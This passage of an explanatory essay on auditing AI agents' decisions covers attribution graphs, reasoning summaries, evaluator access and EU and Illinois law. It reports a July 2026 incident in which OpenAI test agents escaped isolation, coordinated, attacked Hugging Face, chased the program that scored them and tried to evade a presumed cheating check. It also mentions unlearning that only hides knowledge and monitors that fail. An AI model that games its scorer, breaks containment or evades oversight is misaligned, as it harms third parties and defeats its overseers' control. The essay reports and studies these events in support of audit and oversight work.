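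An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. The retailer's agent wrote several hundred tokens, including the tool calls, the reasoning and the email. A long run can contain hundreds of thousands. Most of them don't matter to the decision, but nobody knows beforehand which ones do.

Agents' prompts are also much longer than those in most laboratory examples. With 235 active features per token, as in Haiku, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would have more than two million active features, not counting the connections between them. A decision may also depend on several calculations in a row, such as choosing to open the file, reading the note and weighing the score. If there were five calculations, and the method had an independent one-in-four chance of explaining each, researchers could explain all five in about one case in a thousand. Real chances wouldn't be independent, but explaining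 the whole sequence is clearly harder than explaining any single calculation in it.

AI may take over much of this work. Tigges and colleagues already use agents to describe neurons, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that GPT-6 Astra used only a small model's parameters to work out that the model had learned to play the video game Pong. Astra also repaired a known fault in a small language model, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. Both models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, thinks a comprehensive understanding of the leading models is still a long way off.

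When several agents share a task, the trace has to follow the decision through more than one model. If one agent refuses the request because a second agent called the applicant a "difficult payer", explaining why the second agent used those words requires a trace of its model, which may have entirely different features.

Lack of access is a separate obstacle. All these methods need the model's activations, and most need its parameters. The companies behind Claude and GPT-6 Astra don't release either, so the retailer couldn't build a graph of its agent's refusal even if the method worked perfectly. With an open-weight model, it could try the public software *circuit-tracer*, which draws attribution graphs, but only for models for which somebody has already trained a substitute. Results from an open model wouldn't show what a closed one had done with the same note.

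### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model's internal computation matters less when the model writes out its reasoning, because the writing divides a long computation into shorter ones with readable text between them. This is true even if the text is an unreliable explanation.

Some designs let a model reason without writing out its steps. In a looped transformer, the text representation passes through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Other research models feed their activations back in directly and use no words for the intermediate steps. Press reports said that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. They also write that no leading model has been confirmed to reason in internal states instead of text. OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor and needs written reasoning less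 often, but this doesn't establish that its design is looped, because an ordinary model could also improve at reasoning in a single pass.

If such designs spread, internal tracing will become more necessary and more difficult. If a model ran through its 60 layers eight times, researchers would have to follow 480 layers of calculation for each token. The errors of today's substitutes already build up over far fewer layers. Davies and Bearman want developers to let qualified outsiders check the relevant details of a model's design, so that the public doesn't have to rely on press reports.

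### Are people any easier to trace?

The retailer might again point to the credit manager, since nobody can trace her decisions through her brain either. If the law accepts her account of her reasons, it seems unfair to require a map of every feature in the model.

The objection is right that an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would not help an applicant. In some ways, a model is also easier to study than a credit manager. Researchers can record all of the model's activity, rerun it from the same point and suppress one feature at a time, but they cannot erase a manager's memory of the staff note and repeat the decision.

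But the comparison doesn't show that a model's account of itself deserves as much trust as a person's. A manager remembers at least some of how she made a decision. Others can question her about it, and she will be held to her answer when the next customer has the same score. People also know from long experience how haste, prejudice or a bad mood can lead someone to a wrong decision, so they know what to ask. Few are used to questioning a system that adds two numbers by one method and fluently describes another.

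A model's mistake can also affect more people than a person's. If a manager takes "be careful" as a hint of fraud, her mistake affects the files she handles, while the same mistake by the agent affects every customer with a similar note, and perhaps the customers of every other company that uses the same model.

It would therefore be reasonable to ask the retailer for less than a full trace, but for more than the retailer asks of the manager. The retailer can rerun the agent and test the agent's stated reasons, so it should have to do so before relying on them.

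### Are partial tools enough for an audit?

Researchers who work on these tools often argue that an audit doesn't need a complete trace. An auditor checking a model for a hidden flaw needs only one good lead that other evidence can confirm, so a tool that succeeds in 15% of attempts is useful.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some support for this view. Individual neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through extra training. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search. They usually did less well than programs trained on labelled examples, so knowing what a neuron means doesn't make it the best detector.

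Shone and Dunlap's most persuasive case concerns "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. The models give fewer correct answers to test questions after this training, so an auditor who looked only at the answers could have concluded that they had forgotten and approved them.

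The argument works for finding faults but much less well for ruling them out, because a fault in the retailer's agent may lie in the part of the activity that the tool doesn't cover. It also works better for a model's general tendencies than for one decision. The supplier could run a thousand invented customer files through the model and check whether warnings from staff regularly activate features related to fraud. If they did, and suppressing those features made refusals rarer, the credit manager would have good reason to block the notes, but the applicant would still have only a probable explanation of what happened on 7 July.

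## What can an outside auditor establish?

In its letter, the retailer told the applicant which sources the agent had read and which check it had skipped. An auditor who wants to verify this without taking the word of the retailer or the model company depends on what the two companies will show them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that companies give to outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model text and reads its replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token. White-box access covers all the activations and lets the evaluator change them or train the model further.

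The same scale works for decisions about people, though an auditor of agents also needs the trace and, for some questions, the training records.

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor could establish about the €600 refusal | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the agent refuses invented applicants more often when their file contains a warning | What happened on 7 July |
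| The trace | Which sources the agent read and which instructions it ignored | Whether the note mattered |
| The trace and the same model, for reruns | That the note made a refusal more likely | How the model interpreted the note |
| Raw written reasoning | What the model wrote before it refused | Whether that text reflects the cause |
| Weights and activations | Whether suppressing features related to fraud makes refusals rarer | Most of the computation |
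| Training records | Whether training rewarded the model for leaving such notes out of its reasoning | What happened in this run |

Testing only an agent's outputs finds common faults but misses rare ones. If the agent wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, an auditor who submits 300 invented applications has a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it wrongly refuses 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. The auditor also has to think of the right cases to test. Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box results depend heavily on what the evaluator tries, and that such tests are unreliable for finding behaviour that occurs only in response to a particular trigger. For example, an auditor who had never seen the retailer's files would be unlikely to think of adding "be careful" to a customer note.

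Access to the model's probabilities would reduce the number of runs an auditor needs. The retailer's 20 runs with the note ended in 16 refusals, so the true refusal rate is probably between about 58% and 92%. An auditor who could see the probabilities could calculate the chance of a refusal at step 6 directly. That figure would apply only to the reasoning the model had written up to then, so the auditor would still need several runs.

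Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from access to the model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which model companies can choose to sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can often find only obvious faults in so short a time. More information doesn't make up for shallow access. Even with the full training data, an evaluator who could read only outputs would find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger.

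### Summaries in place of reasoning

An auditor of the retailer's agent may not get the raw written reasoning, because many model companies show their customers only a summary. Davies and Bearman give two reasons they consider legitimate. Competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and a model sometimes writes dangerous information in its reasoning that it leaves out of its answer.

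Critics of withholding a model's raw reasoning argue that it prevents outsiders from checking what a company claims about that reasoning. A company may report that the reasoning is readable, that it is faithful, or that a monitor catches most misconduct by reading it. These claims all rest on tests of the raw text, so nobody without that text can reproduce the results.

Summaries cause a similar problem in the €600 case. If the retailer has only a summary of the model's reasoning and it doesn't mention the staff note, the retailer can't tell whether the reasoning left out the note or discussed it at length and the summary omitted it. In the second case, the model company has the best available lead, and neither the retailer nor the auditor knows it exists.

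Both reasons for secrecy are stronger arguments against publishing the reasoning than against showing it to a few auditors bound by confidentiality. Davies and Bearman propose giving auditors this kind of access, and companies have done so before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. A company can also keep its model on its own servers and let auditors work through a restricted connection or at its offices.

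The risk of leaks remains. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Six days at OpenAI

One of the most detailed outside accounts of why agents acted as they did concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

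OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. On 26 August 2026, they gave preliminary answers to seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The questions included what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions.

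The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators had two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

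Before relying on these records, the investigators had to find out how much was missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify the agent behind only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators repeated the test. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the agent that probably wrote six more.

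An auditor could test the retailer's logs in the same way, by collecting 100 refusal emails from customers and checking whether each has a matching trace. This test can reveal runs that nobody logged, which a hash chain can't do.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, then tested the method by hiding some of the known times and predicting them. The typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

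Some of the records were false, but all the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small-scale tests. METR has since argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security systems.

### How the investigators inferred motive

To find out why agents had joined the attack, the investigators took the 100 that joined during the busiest hour and had AI agents label the reasons in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons:

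| Reason found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that scored their task | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To get their target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

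The scoring program seemed to be the main reason for about 60% of these agents, and the solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. More seriously, the labels describe what the agents wrote, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model.

However, the agents' conduct supports the same conclusion. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, so wanting the answers doesn't explain the later attack well. They carried on because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage.

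As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. An auditor who saw only the agents' actions could hardly have guessed that they were trying to fool one, which shows how much raw reasoning can add to a trace.

The investigators couldn't confirm the motive by experiment. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use. With access to it, someone could have restarted the agents with one added sentence, telling them that nobody would check how they had got their answers, and counted how many still joined the attack. This test would have been equivalent to rerunning the €600 request without the note.

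### An AI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so reading 1,300 transcripts of only that length would take more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

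These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Their reports may therefore have made the reasoning of the agents under study look more innocent than it was, or the teamwork of those agents more impressive. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

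GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught them. Another auditor could reduce this risk by giving the same records to models from different companies and having people read the passages on which the models disagree. This would help less if the models all tended to accept the same false claims.

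### Objections to the terms

*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which The Indian Express republished from The New York Times, reports several objections to the outside investigation. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI set the terms, and the investigators could study the logs only in its offices. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the investigators covered a small part of the events and arguably not the most important one, since the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders inspect nuclear plants and aircraft, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

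OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited quotations of raw reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

Wijk and colleagues state in their report that they took no payment apart from the free computing, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by the concern that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They still stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked.

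This candour is a reason to trust what the report states, but it is weaker evidence that the report is complete, because the company under investigation chose the questions and dates.

In July, METR described a fuller kind of investigation that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What the three investigators had |
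|---|---|
| All the models involved, to reproduce the behaviour | Not the model that ran about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete ones, from the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; training was out of scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retraining without part of the data | None; training was out of scope |

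The next round of access will last longer. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

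That last rule is a good one because it shows readers where the evidence stops. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, makes the same complaint in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

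### Five figures for every model

Investigations like these start after something goes wrong, or when a company agrees to one. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the same information about written reasoning regularly, so that outsiders can see whether it is becoming less useful for monitoring. They chose five indicators from 21 candidates and examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They gave all three companies the same mark on every indicator.

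| Indicator | What it should show | Disclosure by each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and to details of the model's design | Whether the model still needs to write out its reasoning | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the model's actual computation | Partial |
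| Detection | The share of harmful actions that a monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions | Full |

A "partial" mark usually means a company reported on only one kind of task, gave only summaries, or published the result in a research paper rather than with the model. For faithfulness, Anthropic and OpenAI publish some test results, while Google discusses the subject mainly in separate research. Even where companies get full marks for uplift, their figures are no easier to compare than their faithfulness results.

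The audit covers what companies disclose, so a company could get full marks even if the results it reports are terrible. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. They also let developers choose the test, partly to make the figures harder to game. This is understandable, but it does not fix the lack of common tests that Davies and Bearman complain about.

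Their main remedy is to have the audit repeated by someone with more access than the public has, either evaluators who work inside the companies or an "Independent Verification Organization", a separate body that would check the companies' claims. Such a body could tell the retailer which model's reasoning deserves more trust in general, but it couldn't tell the applicant whether the reasoning was faithful on 7 July.

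### What the law can compel

All the access described so far was voluntary. In the EU, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the kind most agents run on, since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

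Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. The Commission can do this if a provider's documents leave it unclear whether the provider is meeting its obligations, or to investigate EU-wide risks. This could give the experts deeper access than OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues. But the Commission would be examining the model and its provider, and an applicant who was refused €600 by a shop has no right to demand an evaluation.

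An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first US state law to require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo independent audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. They will probably concentrate on how a developer manages large risks, since similar laws in California and New York deal with companies' safety plans and serious incidents. An annual audit of the developer is unlikely to cover a single decision by a customer's agent.

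Neither power therefore covers the reasons for a single decision. Data protection law comes closer, because an authority can also demand information from the retailer's processors and, under Article 58 of the GDPR, inspect their equipment. If the model company has kept the raw reasoning from 7 July, the authority could demand it even though the retailer received only a summary. A court weighing trade secrets against the applicant's right to an explanation could ask for the same text.

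The authority would be less likely to obtain the model's activations, because a company has little reason to store billions of numbers for every request. The authority's experts could recreate them by running the same version of the model on the same text, if the company still had that version, but they could only partly interpret the results with today's tools.
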